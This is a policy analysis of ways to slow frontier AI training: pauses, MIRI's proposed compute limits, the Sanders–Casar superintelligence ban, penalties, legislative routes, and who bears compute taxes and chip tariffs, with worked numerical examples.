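### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

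In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if labs didn't agree to it quickly. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists made this call, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Sanders.

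The letter set no compute limit, so each lab had to guess whether a planned model would turn out more powerful than GPT-4. It also set no penalty, and the leading labs kept training. Two lab heads have since supported slowing down if others do too, according to quotes published by Sanders' office. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down.

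In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft international agreement that sets exact limits and a way to check them. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring, and track any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms could make the limit ineffective.

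These limits are very low. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs a few million dollars at 2026 prices, and GPT-4 used more than ten times as much compute. The cluster limit is low because a small cluster running for many months can do the work of a large data centre. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which gives the coalition time to find the cluster, but 200 could do it in less than six months.

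The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of systems at or above 10^25 FLOP. The pause would begin at once and end when a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody can say how long that would take, and a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

The wording of the permanent ban has changed. In an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The 23 September definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy humanity or take power from it. Both definitions depend on what a model can do, which a lab finds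 out only by training the model, whereas the lab can calculate a run's FLOP beforehand.

In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to ban an input to training. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Inspectors could easily spot a data centre under construction, so the rule would be easy to enforce. But labs could still train any model in existing data centres, and the rule would restrict computing for customers as much as computing for training.

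Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a pause with almost no preparation by ordering companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers. They see this as a stopgap. Afterwards, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. That would leave only 5% for private development, about a tenth of the share OpenAI used for R&D in 2025. Alternatively, they would let a company automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Neither rule would require officials to judge individual runs.

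Some people who fear superintelligence think the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed. Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The pause would also stop every lab above the threshold, however strong the evidence that its model was safe, whereas a licence would give the lab a way to present that evidence.

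### Catching a run before it ends

A tax authority can audit a lab and collect what it owes after the training run is over. If a lab reports 5 × 10^26 FLOP and an auditor finds two years later that it used 10^27, the lab pays the missing tax with interest and a penalty. Faivre and Cen count this as a practical strength of taxes, because companies already know how to file them and governments already know how to audit and collect them.

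A ban has failed once the forbidden model exists. A court can punish the lab, but it can't make people forget how the model works, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can keep using it. The government therefore needs to find the training run while it is going on, and has little time to do so because large data centres can finish a run quickly. A 2023–24 U.S. Senate bill defined a "covered data center" as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

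| Limit on a run | Time to reach it in such a data centre, at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 33 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 hours |

The further a limit lies below what existing clusters can do, the more its enforcement depends on continuous monitoring of the chips. Monthly inspections might catch a run on its way to 10^26 FLOP, but a lab could pass the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill over a long weekend and MIRI's limit overnight. Rules on a company's overall use of computing are easier to monitor, because diverting chips for one weekend hardly changes a lab's share for the year. Taxes on training also raise the question of how to audit the use of compute.

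Late detection can also be a problem for a tax, because a tax bill can't undo a disaster caused by a model from a hidden run. But a government that chooses a tax has accepted that some labs will pay and train anyway, so if it discovers a run late, it mainly loses revenue and deterrence. A licence falls between a tax and a ban. Labs that apply announce their runs, so inspectors know where to look, but inspectors still have to find the labs that never applied.

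### How large does the penalty have to be?

For a lab that weighs only money, a fine works if:

Chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule

In the earlier example, a ban above 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost Lab A $193 million in profit, which is what it would gain by secretly training at its preferred size. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the fine has to exceed $386 million to deter this. Once Lab A's gain per doubling triples, the gain from cheating is $2.9 billion, and the fine has to exceed $5.8 billion. A legislature that writes a dollar amount into the law would have to keep raising it.

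A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the 2025 testing bill, comes to $365 million a year. If it applied to Lab A's training after the market had tripled, the lab would do better to break the rule openly and pay, and the fine would in effect be a tax. A fine based on turnover rises as the company grows. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

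A fine can't take more than a company has, so a start-up worth $1 billion has no more to fear from a $10 billion fine than from a $1 billion one. If it expects to go bankrupt without a better model, it has little to fear from either. The Sanders–Casar bill therefore adds other penalties. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a "corporate death penalty" that would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, and prison terms of up to 20 years, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

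Seizing the model suits a ban well because it takes away the whole gain, however large, provided officials reach the model before anyone copies it. Prison deters executives even when their company could compensate them for a fine. The recklessness requirement matters for prison sentences because a team might train a system that meets the definition of superintelligence without expecting to. The threat to dissolve a company is less credible. A government would hesitate to close a lab with hundreds of millions of users over one oversized run, and a lab that expects this hesitation may take the risk.

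A tax also needs penalties, but a lab that evades it gains only from not paying. Under the 100% tax, Lab A could save at most $500 million by hiding its whole run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or gain somewhat more if it also returned the run to its preferred size. Ordinary tax law can handle sums like these, but measuring the run is harder.

### The legal routes

A US tax can pass the Senate through budget reconciliation without the 60 votes out of 100 that most other bills need. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that changes neither revenue nor spending, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes.

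Congress could probably pass a compute tax through reconciliation, along with the reporting needed to collect it, but almost certainly not a licence or a ban. In 2025, for example, Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to abolish both the $200 federal tax on transferring a gun silencer and the requirement that its owner register it. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that removing the registration scheme broke the Byrd rule, so Congress cut the tax to zero and left the registration in place.

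A very high tax might not qualify either. If the government's budget analysts expect every lab to stay below the threshold, they will estimate that the tax raises nothing, and a senator can object that it has no effect on the budget. Reconciliation is therefore better suited to a tax that labs will pay than to one that acts as a ban. Revenue from a tax could also support the other instruments. Faivre and Cen suggest using revenue from AI taxes to fund oversight, which could include the examiners and inspectors that a licence needs.

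After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a tax through reconciliation, but a licence or a ban would need the votes of at least four Republican senators, unless the majority first changed the Senate's rules. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November and has to start again in the new Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in the old one.

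President Trump can also veto any of these bills, including a tax. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and the Democrats have neither. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". So until January 2029, a simple majority is enough only for a tax that he is willing to sign. A president could impose a chip tariff without a vote in Congress, because a 1962 trade law allows tariffs on imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security.

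In the European Union, a tax is harder to pass than most regulation. An EU tax needs the agreement of all 27 governments, while most regulation, including the AI Act, needs the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of 15 countries with 65% of the population. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and a few countries, including Ireland, blocked it. A carbon and energy tax proposed in 1992 also failed for lack of unanimity. In 2003 the EU instead adopted a cap on emissions with tradable permits, which needed only a qualified majority.

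## Who ends up paying a compute tax or a chip tariff?

A tax law specifies which company must pay the government, but that company can often recover some of the money by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. Economists call the final division of the cost the tax's incidence.

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) says data centre operators and chip importers and exporters would pay chip taxes, while AI companies and their business customers would pay taxes on AI products. These parties would send the money, but the cost can end up with chip makers through lower chip prices, with investors in labs through lower lab profits, or with customers through higher prices or worse models. It can also fall on others who want the same chips, although some of them may gain.

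Which side of a sale the government taxes makes little difference to who bears the cost. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour, the government adds a $1 tax, and a lab will pay no more than $3 in total. The chip's owner keeps $2, whether the owner or the lab pays the tax to the government. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a think tank's case against the tax, argues that AI would become more expensive to deploy whether the government taxed data centres or their customers. That is true only if chip owners can pass the tax on, which they may not be able to do when chips are scarce.

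Existing contracts are an exception. If a rental contract lets the owner add new taxes to the bill, the lab pays them from the first day. If it fixes a total price, the owner pays them until the contract expires.

### When nobody can make more chips

Suppose 100 units of computing exist and nobody can add more this year. Buyers spend $60 on training and $40 on inference, whatever the price per unit. The price is therefore $1 a unit, so training gets 60 units and inference gets 40.

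Now suppose the government puts a 100% tax on all computing. Buyers still have only $100, and half of it goes to the government, so sellers receive 50 cents a unit. They accept this because an idle chip would earn nothing. The tax raises $50, all of it from sellers. Buyers still pay $1 a unit including the tax, so training isn't restrained and still gets 60 units.

If the government taxes only training, half of the $60 goes to the government and $30 reaches the sellers, along with the $40 for inference:

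Sellers' price = ($30 + $40) ÷ 100 units = $0.70

Training now costs $1.40 a unit including the tax, so the lab's fixed $60 training budget buys about 43 units. Inference costs 70 cents a unit, so $40 buys about 57. Training falls by 29% rather than 50% because the tax doubles a price that has itself fallen by 30%, which leaves the lab paying 40% more per unit than before.

The government collects $30, and sellers receive $30 less. Labs spend as much on training as before but get less computing for it, while users of inference get 43% more for the same money.

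The cheaper chips also weaken the tax as a brake. A 40% rise in the price of computing delays a run of a given size by about two and a half months at today's growth rate, half the delay calculated earlier for a full doubling. With fixed supply and fixed budgets, the general rule is:

Rise in the price of taxed computing = tax rate × share of spending that the tax leaves out

In the example, that is 100% × 40%. Chip makers absorb less of a narrower tax, and a tax on final runs alone would be much narrower. If final runs account for a twentieth of all spending on computing, a 100% tax on them lowers the sellers' price by only 2.5% and raises the cost of a final run by 95%, which shrinks the run by 49%.

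The fixed budget for inference is a reasonable approximation. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that use of language models falls by slightly more than 1% when the price rises by 1%, which leaves spending almost unchanged. The estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run. Demand may respond more strongly over several years because businesses have more time to change how they work.

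### When supply can respond

If chip makers cut production when prices fall, they bear less of the tax and buyers bear more. The table repeats the example for different responses.

| | Supply fixed at 100 units | Supply falls about 1% for each 1% fall in price | Sellers supply any amount at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100% tax on all computing** | | | |
| Sellers' price | $0.50 | $0.71 | $1.00 |
| Units for training | 60 | 42 | 30 |
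| Units for inference | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| **100% tax on training only** | | | |
| Sellers' price | $0.70 | $0.84 | $1.00 |
| Units for training | 43 | 36 | 30 |
| Units for inference | 57 | 48 | 40 |

The left-hand column resembles the first year of a tax, when most of the chips already exist or are on order. The right-hand column is closer to many years later, when investors have had time to respond by building fewer factories. A tax on all computing therefore falls first on chip makers and chip owners, then gradually shifts to users. It restrains training late, by making all computing scarcer. A tax on training alone restrains training from the start, because chips move to inference.

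### How scarce are chips, and who earns the profit?

For most of 2026, chips were scarce and rents rose. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) reported that the supply of critical inputs in October could not keep up with demand. CCIA is a trade association that opposes the tariffs, but rental prices support its description. In December, however, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents, so the fixed-supply case may fit 2027 less well.

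Chip makers could absorb a large tax without losing money on the chips they make. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter to 25 October as 74.8%, so each dollar of sales cost about 25 cents to produce. Even at half the price, Nvidia would receive almost twice its production costs. The company expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

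Nvidia had also committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity by the end of October, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Such commitments give it a strong reason to keep selling, even at a lower price. But gross margin excludes research and other overheads, so lower prices could still reduce what Nvidia spends on designing later chips.

Nvidia's high margins mean it could absorb a tax, but they don't show that it would. A single seller with a constant cost per chip and straight-line demand passes half of a fixed tax per chip on to buyers, however large its margin. Nvidia would absorb most of the tax only if something other than its pricing, such as its suppliers' capacity, determined the number of chips sold. Cloud companies that bought chips before rents rose also earn some of the profit from scarcity, and a tax on rentals would take part of that.

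### Does a tax on a finished run make tokens more expensive?

Once a lab has trained a model, the cost of the run and the tax on it are sunk costs, meaning the lab can't recover them. The lab then sets the price that will earn the most from now on, which depends on customers, competitors and the cost of serving another token. Having paid the tax gives it no reason to raise that price, because if a higher price would earn more, the lab would already be charging it.

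In a simple example, three identical labs serve customers at a cost of $2 per million tokens. Customers would buy 1,000 trillion tokens a year at a price of zero, and they buy 100 trillion fewer for each dollar added to the price per million. Each lab decides how much to offer, given what the others offer. The price then settles at $4, and each lab sells 200 trillion tokens and earns $400 million after serving costs. A training run costs $300 million, which leaves each lab $100 million.

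If the government unexpectedly taxes the finished runs at 100%, each lab owes $300 million and ends up losing $200 million. A lab that offered fewer tokens to raise the price would lose more, so the price stays at $4 and the labs' investors bear the whole tax.

A 100% tax on the cost of inference works differently. Each million tokens now costs $4 to serve, and the price rises to $5.50. Customers pay three-quarters of the tax on each token they still buy, and they buy a quarter fewer. (With more labs, the customers' share would be larger, because competition leaves less profit to absorb the tax.)

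| | Labs | Price per million tokens | Each lab's profit after training and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3 | $4.00 | $100 million |
| Surprise 100% tax on finished runs | 3 | $4.00 | −$200 million |
| 100% tax on inference | 3 | $5.50 | −$75 million |
| 100% tax on the next runs, known in advance | 2 | $4.67 | $111 million |

Even a tax on inference may not raise prices if a lab's chips are all busy. The lab is then already charging whatever brings demand down to its capacity, so the tax comes out of its profit. Anthropic was close to this position in 2026 because it was short of chips. A tax on training could make tokens cheaper for a while, since a lab that moves chips from training to inference has more tokens to sell.

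### How the cost reaches customers anyway

A lab can avoid a tax on a run it hasn't started. In the last row of the table, the next run costs $600 million including the tax, but each of the three labs expects to earn only $400 million after serving costs, so one drops out. The other two then earn $711 million each before training costs, and the token price rises by 17% even though tokens aren't taxed. The two remaining labs make slightly more profit than before.

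More realistically, labs would shrink their training runs before they gave up training. Customers would then pay the same price for a weaker model. If they value better models as highly as Lab A's customers did in the earlier example, they may lose more than the government collects.

Delay also slows the fall in the price of a given level of ability. If that price falls by two-thirds each year and a tax delays the whole decline by three months, customers at any date pay about 32% more than they would have without the tax. The real effect would probably be smaller, because cheaper chips and better serving software also lower prices, and a tax on final training runs doesn't directly slow either.

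The sunk-cost argument has an exception. When Britain auctioned third-generation mobile phone licences in 2000, the winners paid £22.5 billion, and critics worried that callers would end up paying. Offerman and Potters tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?* (2006), in which people played firms that set prices. When several firms shared a market, those that had paid to enter charged more on average than those that had entered free, because they colluded more often. When one firm had the market to itself, the fee made no difference to its average price.

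The result is relevant because frontier AI has few sellers. But the participants played for small sums with no competition authority watching them, and the experiment can't show how strongly a lab would react. The result is a reason to doubt that a training tax would leave prices unchanged, but it isn't evidence that they would rise much.

Open-weight models limit how much the labs could charge. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less to use than comparable closed ones. A tax on new training runs doesn't raise the cost of serving existing open-weight models, so a lab that raised its prices would risk losing customers to them. Yet many customers already pay more for closed models, so they don't regard the open ones as close substitutes. A tax on all inference would affect both kinds, at least in data centres within the country, so open-weight competition would do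 less to hold prices down.

Businesses that use AI pass costs on in turn. Albrecht compares a compute tax to a tariff on car parts, which can compound along a supply chain until a 10% duty acts like a 30% tax on the finished car. Compounding on that scale requires several rounds of tax or mark-ups. If the government taxes computing once, and computing makes up 5% of a drug company's costs, a 20% rise in the price of computing adds 1% to the company's costs. ITIF's worry about smaller firms is more convincing, because they have less power to negotiate the price of computing.

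### What investors lose

A lab owes a compute tax even when it makes no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. They would have to pay a tax on training out of sales or investors' money.

People who already own shares in a lab bear most of a lasting tax. When the government announces the tax, the lab's expected profits fall, and so does the value of its shares. Later buyers pay less for the shares and can still earn a normal return.

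Albrecht argues that the burden shifts to workers over time, because investors put their money elsewhere, leaving workers with less capital to work with and lower wages. This argument is strongest for a permanent tax on all computing in one country. It is weaker for a tax on a few labs' final training runs, which involve a small part of the economy's capital. In the short run, it hardly applies to existing chips, since their owners can't turn them back into money.

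### The chip tariff already in law

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips since 15 January 2026. President Trump imposed it on national-security grounds under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

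The tariff covers chips in two narrow bands, defined by processing power and memory speed. The proclamation defines processing power as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 comes to 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is inside the lower band's range of 14,000 to 17,500. But its memory moves about 3,350 gigabytes a second, and the band's minimum is 4,500, so the tariff doesn't apply. *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered. Nvidia's newer B200 is too powerful for either band.

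Even a covered chip is exempt if the importer will use it in a large American data centre. The proclamation also exempts chips for repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) therefore describes the tariff as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. Trump had earlier said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government took 25% of the sales, and a tariff on chips that pass through the United States would collect that share. The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. But Nvidia's latest forecast includes no data-centre computing sales to China, so the tariff may currently apply to very few chips.

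The chip tariff exempts large AI data centres, which is almost the opposite of what a government would do if it wanted to restrain frontier training. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data, enough to run roughly 80,000 H100s, not counting cooling. The largest labs' sites qualify easily, while a medium-sized cloud company may owe the full 25% tariff unless another exemption applies. CCIA wants the government to remove the size requirement.

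Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, says the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 with hardly any duty. This overstates the exemption's effect, since the tariff's narrow bands would have spared the newest chips anyway. Under a broader 25% tariff, duty on the same imports would have come to almost $36 billion.

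The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that a Commerce Department review due on 1 July had not appeared. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, the Commerce Secretary plans a broad chip tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. An exempt chip maker could then raise its prices towards those of rivals that pay the tariff, and keep the increase.

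In late November, Taiwan's government said that Washington still hadn't published the broader rates. 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that Taiwan has negotiated a duty-free quota of chips and a maximum tariff of 15% on chips beyond it.

| US tariff | Legal basis | Rate | Treatment of AI chips and servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff, from 15 January 2026 | Section 232 | 25% | Two narrow bands of chips, with large data centres exempt |
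| Forced-labour tariffs, from 24 July 2026 | Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 10% or 12.5% | Broad exemptions, largely carried over from earlier tariffs |
| Overcapacity tariffs, proposed 25 November 2026 | Section 301 | Up to 15–35%, by country | Mostly exempt, but up to 10% on technology from China |
| Broader chip tariff, in preparation | Section 232 | Not published | Could include servers |

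The two Section 301 measures rebuild the general tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. Mondaq's *From IEEPA To Section 301* (2026) describes the forced-labour tariffs on 60 countries, and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes the proposed tariffs on 14 economies that the government accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, servers, chips and most chip-making equipment are on the list of exemptions, and the government must announce its final decision by 11 March 2027.

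The details of a tariff still matter to data centre builders. 羅 (2026) reports in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* that the draft for Taiwan exempts complete servers, but exempts power supplies, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately only if they are for civil aircraft. A company importing finished servers would therefore avoid the duty that a company importing those parts to assemble servers in America would pay.

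### What studies of recent tariffs found

When a foreign seller absorbs a tariff, it lowers its pre-duty price, and researchers can look for that drop in customs data. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), by Amiti and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American companies and consumers bore nearly 90% of the cost. The Kiel Institute's *America's Own Goal* (2026) put their share at 96%.

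Shoppers didn't pay the full cost of the U.S. tariffs at once. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez found in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (2025) that retail prices rose by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tariff rate within months. Imports make up only part of a shop's costs, and American companies absorbed some of the duty at first.

Nobody seems to have measured pass-through for the 2026 chip tariff, and its many exemptions would leave little to measure. Studies of other goods may be a poor guide, because AI chips have very high margins and limited supply, and American buyers make up a large share of demand. If American buyers account for 70% of world spending on chips, and both chip supply and each country's budget are fixed, then by the earlier rule a 25% American tariff would raise the price to American buyers by 25% × 30%, or 7.5%. Chip makers would receive 14% less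 per chip, and foreign buyers would get 16% more chips for their money. Pass-through would be only 30%, compared with about 90% for other goods.

CCIA's estimate treats a 25% tariff on chips and servers as a 15.6% tax on building data centres, which is what a builder would pay if sellers absorbed none of the tariff and the taxed equipment made up 62% of the cost. CCIA calculates that this would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. Its estimate of the yearly cost rose from $90 billion in June to $180 billion by October, mainly because planned spending had grown. These figures come from an industry association's model, and they would be much smaller if chip makers absorbed most of the tariff.

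Even CCIA's rate would hardly slow frontier training. If a 15.6% rise in construction costs raised the price of computing by the same amount, and labs had fixed budgets, the earlier formula gives a delay of about a month. With 30% pass-through, the price of computing would rise 4.7% and the delay would be about ten days.

A profitable importer doesn't bear the full duty either, because it can deduct the cost of equipment, including the duty, from its taxable profit, often in the first year. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a $25 duty costs the company $19.75, and other taxpayers in effect cover the rest. A loss-making lab that imported its own chips couldn't use the deduction until it made a profit.

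Customs officers can't see what a chip will be used for, so a tariff can spare uses other than frontier training only if the government exempts them and relies on importers to declare them truthfully. Even an honest declaration may not stay true, because a chip lasts for years and its owner can switch it from serving customers to training a model within minutes.

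## Which tax reaches frontier training and little else?

A government could tax computing by measuring chips, kilowatt-hours, a data centre's sales, tokens, the computing a lab uses for research, or the FLOP in a single training run. The easiest of these to measure mostly have little to do with frontier training.

### Seven cents in the dollar

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has published an example of how a frontier lab might divide its compute (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). In the example, 64% goes to capabilities R&D, meaning any research or training that makes models more capable. Another 4% goes to other R&D, 19% to serving customers and 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7% is idle. The last 2% serves customers but also produces data that the lab trains on.

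If R&D takes 68% of the lab's compute and final runs take 10% of that, final runs use about 7% of the total. So of each dollar the lab pays in a tax on all its computing, about 7 cents fall on final runs. Around 61 cents fall on experiments, data generation and other research, 21 cents on serving customers, and 11 cents on classifiers and idle chips.

Both inputs are uncertain. The split is an illustration, and the 10% comes from Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. felipecalerof cautions that this covers one lab in one year and that the ratio could change. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for a leading lab. But the conclusion holds even with quite different numbers. With OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025, the 7 cents become 5. If final runs took 22.6% of R&D spending, as they did at MiniMax, the 7 cents would become 15.

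A tax on all AI computing is even less targeted at frontier training, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Little more than a cent of each dollar raised would come from those two labs' final training runs.

The table compares six tax bases. Its second column shows how much of each tax dollar the example lab bears would fall on final runs.

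| Tax base | Cents per dollar on final runs | What escapes | Who can measure it | Proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7 | Chips already installed | Customs officers and sellers | Chip tariffs |
| Data-centre electricity | 7 | Part of the gain from more efficient chips | Electricity companies | Virginia's tax; Salinas bill |
| Data-centre receipts | 7 | In-house use, unless the law assigns it a value | Tax officials, from company accounts | Wyden draft; Gallego's 10% tax |
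| Tokens sold | 0 | All training and internal use | Labs and cloud companies | Token levies |
| R&D compute | 10 | Methods developed elsewhere | The lab, with an auditor | No bill |
| Final run | 100 | Experiments and data generation | The lab, with an auditor | No bill |

### Chips and electricity

A tax on chips is the broadest of these and, like the existing chip tariff, can't tell training from other uses.

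A tax on electricity is about as broad, but a government can collect it every month instead of once. Virginia began taxing data centres' electricity on 1 July 2026. National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax falls on whoever pays the electricity bill, or on whoever generates the power if the site makes its own. It ends after June 2028 unless the state renews it.

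At this rate, the tax hardly affects training. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so the tax adds 1.4 cents to an hour of computing that rents for $2.74. It would add about $1.1 million to the $220 million cost of a final run of 10^26 FLOP. With an elasticity of 1, the earlier formula gives a delay of about one day. To double the price of computing, Virginia would have to charge about $2.20 per kilowatt-hour, 200 times the current rate, and everyone else with servers in the state would pay it too.

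Virginia caps annual revenue from the tax at $600 million and refunds any excess to companies in proportion to what each paid. Revenue reaches the cap when the industry uses about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Above that level, the effective rate falls as electricity use rises, which is the opposite of what a tax meant to slow computing should do.

Virginia also continues to exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes this as a compromise that keeps the incentive to build while making the industry contribute to energy costs. According to Augusta Free Press' *Spanberger takes a victory lap on her dubious win on data centers*, the exemption is worth $1.9 billion a year, about three times what the electricity tax should raise. Together, the two measures still make computing in Virginia cheaper.

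A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data centre with a capacity above one megawatt. One megawatt powers about 800 H100s, which would need more than 11 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would exempt a small company's server room, but it is far below the capacity of any data centre a frontier lab would train in.

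An electricity tax also favors labs over some smaller users. New chips perform more FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so a lab with the latest hardware pays less tax per FLOP than a university with old machines.

### Data-centre receipts

Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, wants companies that operate data centres to pay a percentage of their gross receipts in tax, meaning their sales before any costs. The committee's Democratic staff published his design in August 2026 as *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, and he released a draft bill in October.

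A company that trains a model on its own chips doesn't sell anything, so a tax on receipts alone would miss it. Google, for example, could run Gemini's entire training in its own data centres without being paid for it. The white paper therefore proposes a minimum figure for receipts. Officials would add up the year's rent, wages and electricity and a portion of the cost of buildings and equipment, then add a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever is larger. If these costs came to $1 billion and the margin were 20%, an operator taxed at 3% would owe at least $36 million.

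This rule would apply only to very large companies. The white paper suggests, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also cover any data centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, far above that $2 billion threshold. Small corporate IT departments and equipment that carries internet traffic would be exempt. Small local operators would also be exempt unless they sold to a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs data centres on the largest scale). Equipment installed before 2024 would reduce the tax for all but the largest operators.

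The August paper proposed a "low single-digit rate". Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that the October draft leaves the rate open but would set a higher rate for data centres that hyperscalers use. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a similar tax at 10%.

If operators added the whole tax to the price of computing, a 3% tax would delay a training run of a given size by about a week, and Gallego's 10% tax by about three weeks. While chips are scarce, operators might not be able to pass the tax on, and it would then come out of their profits, which can be small. Tax Foundation (2025) modelled a $1 billion data centre with $220 million of yearly revenue and $33 million of income before tax. A 10% receipts tax would take $22 million, two-thirds of that income. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an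 AI Subsidy* argues that even a low single-digit rate could raise total taxes above profits in some parts of the country.

That objection is serious for an operator with fixed-price contracts. Over several years, the burden would shift to customers, as it would with any tax on all computing. The tax would also slow everything else in those buildings as much as training.

### The tax breaks

Most of the other federal bills withdraw tax breaks from data centres, which can raise the price of computing as a small new tax would. The largest break is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. A profitable company that discounts future money at 10% a year would lose about $3.50 if it instead had to deduct $100 of chips evenly over five years. A lab without taxable profits would lose nothing at first.

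In the U.S. Congress, Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) lists four tax breaks that data centres would lose under Wyden's draft: bonus depreciation, the advantages of investing in poor areas known as Opportunity Zones, favourable treatment of privately held property trusts, and the research credit. Losing the research credit could affect development more than serving customers, depending on how Congress defines the costs, but it would treat a frontier training run like any other research.

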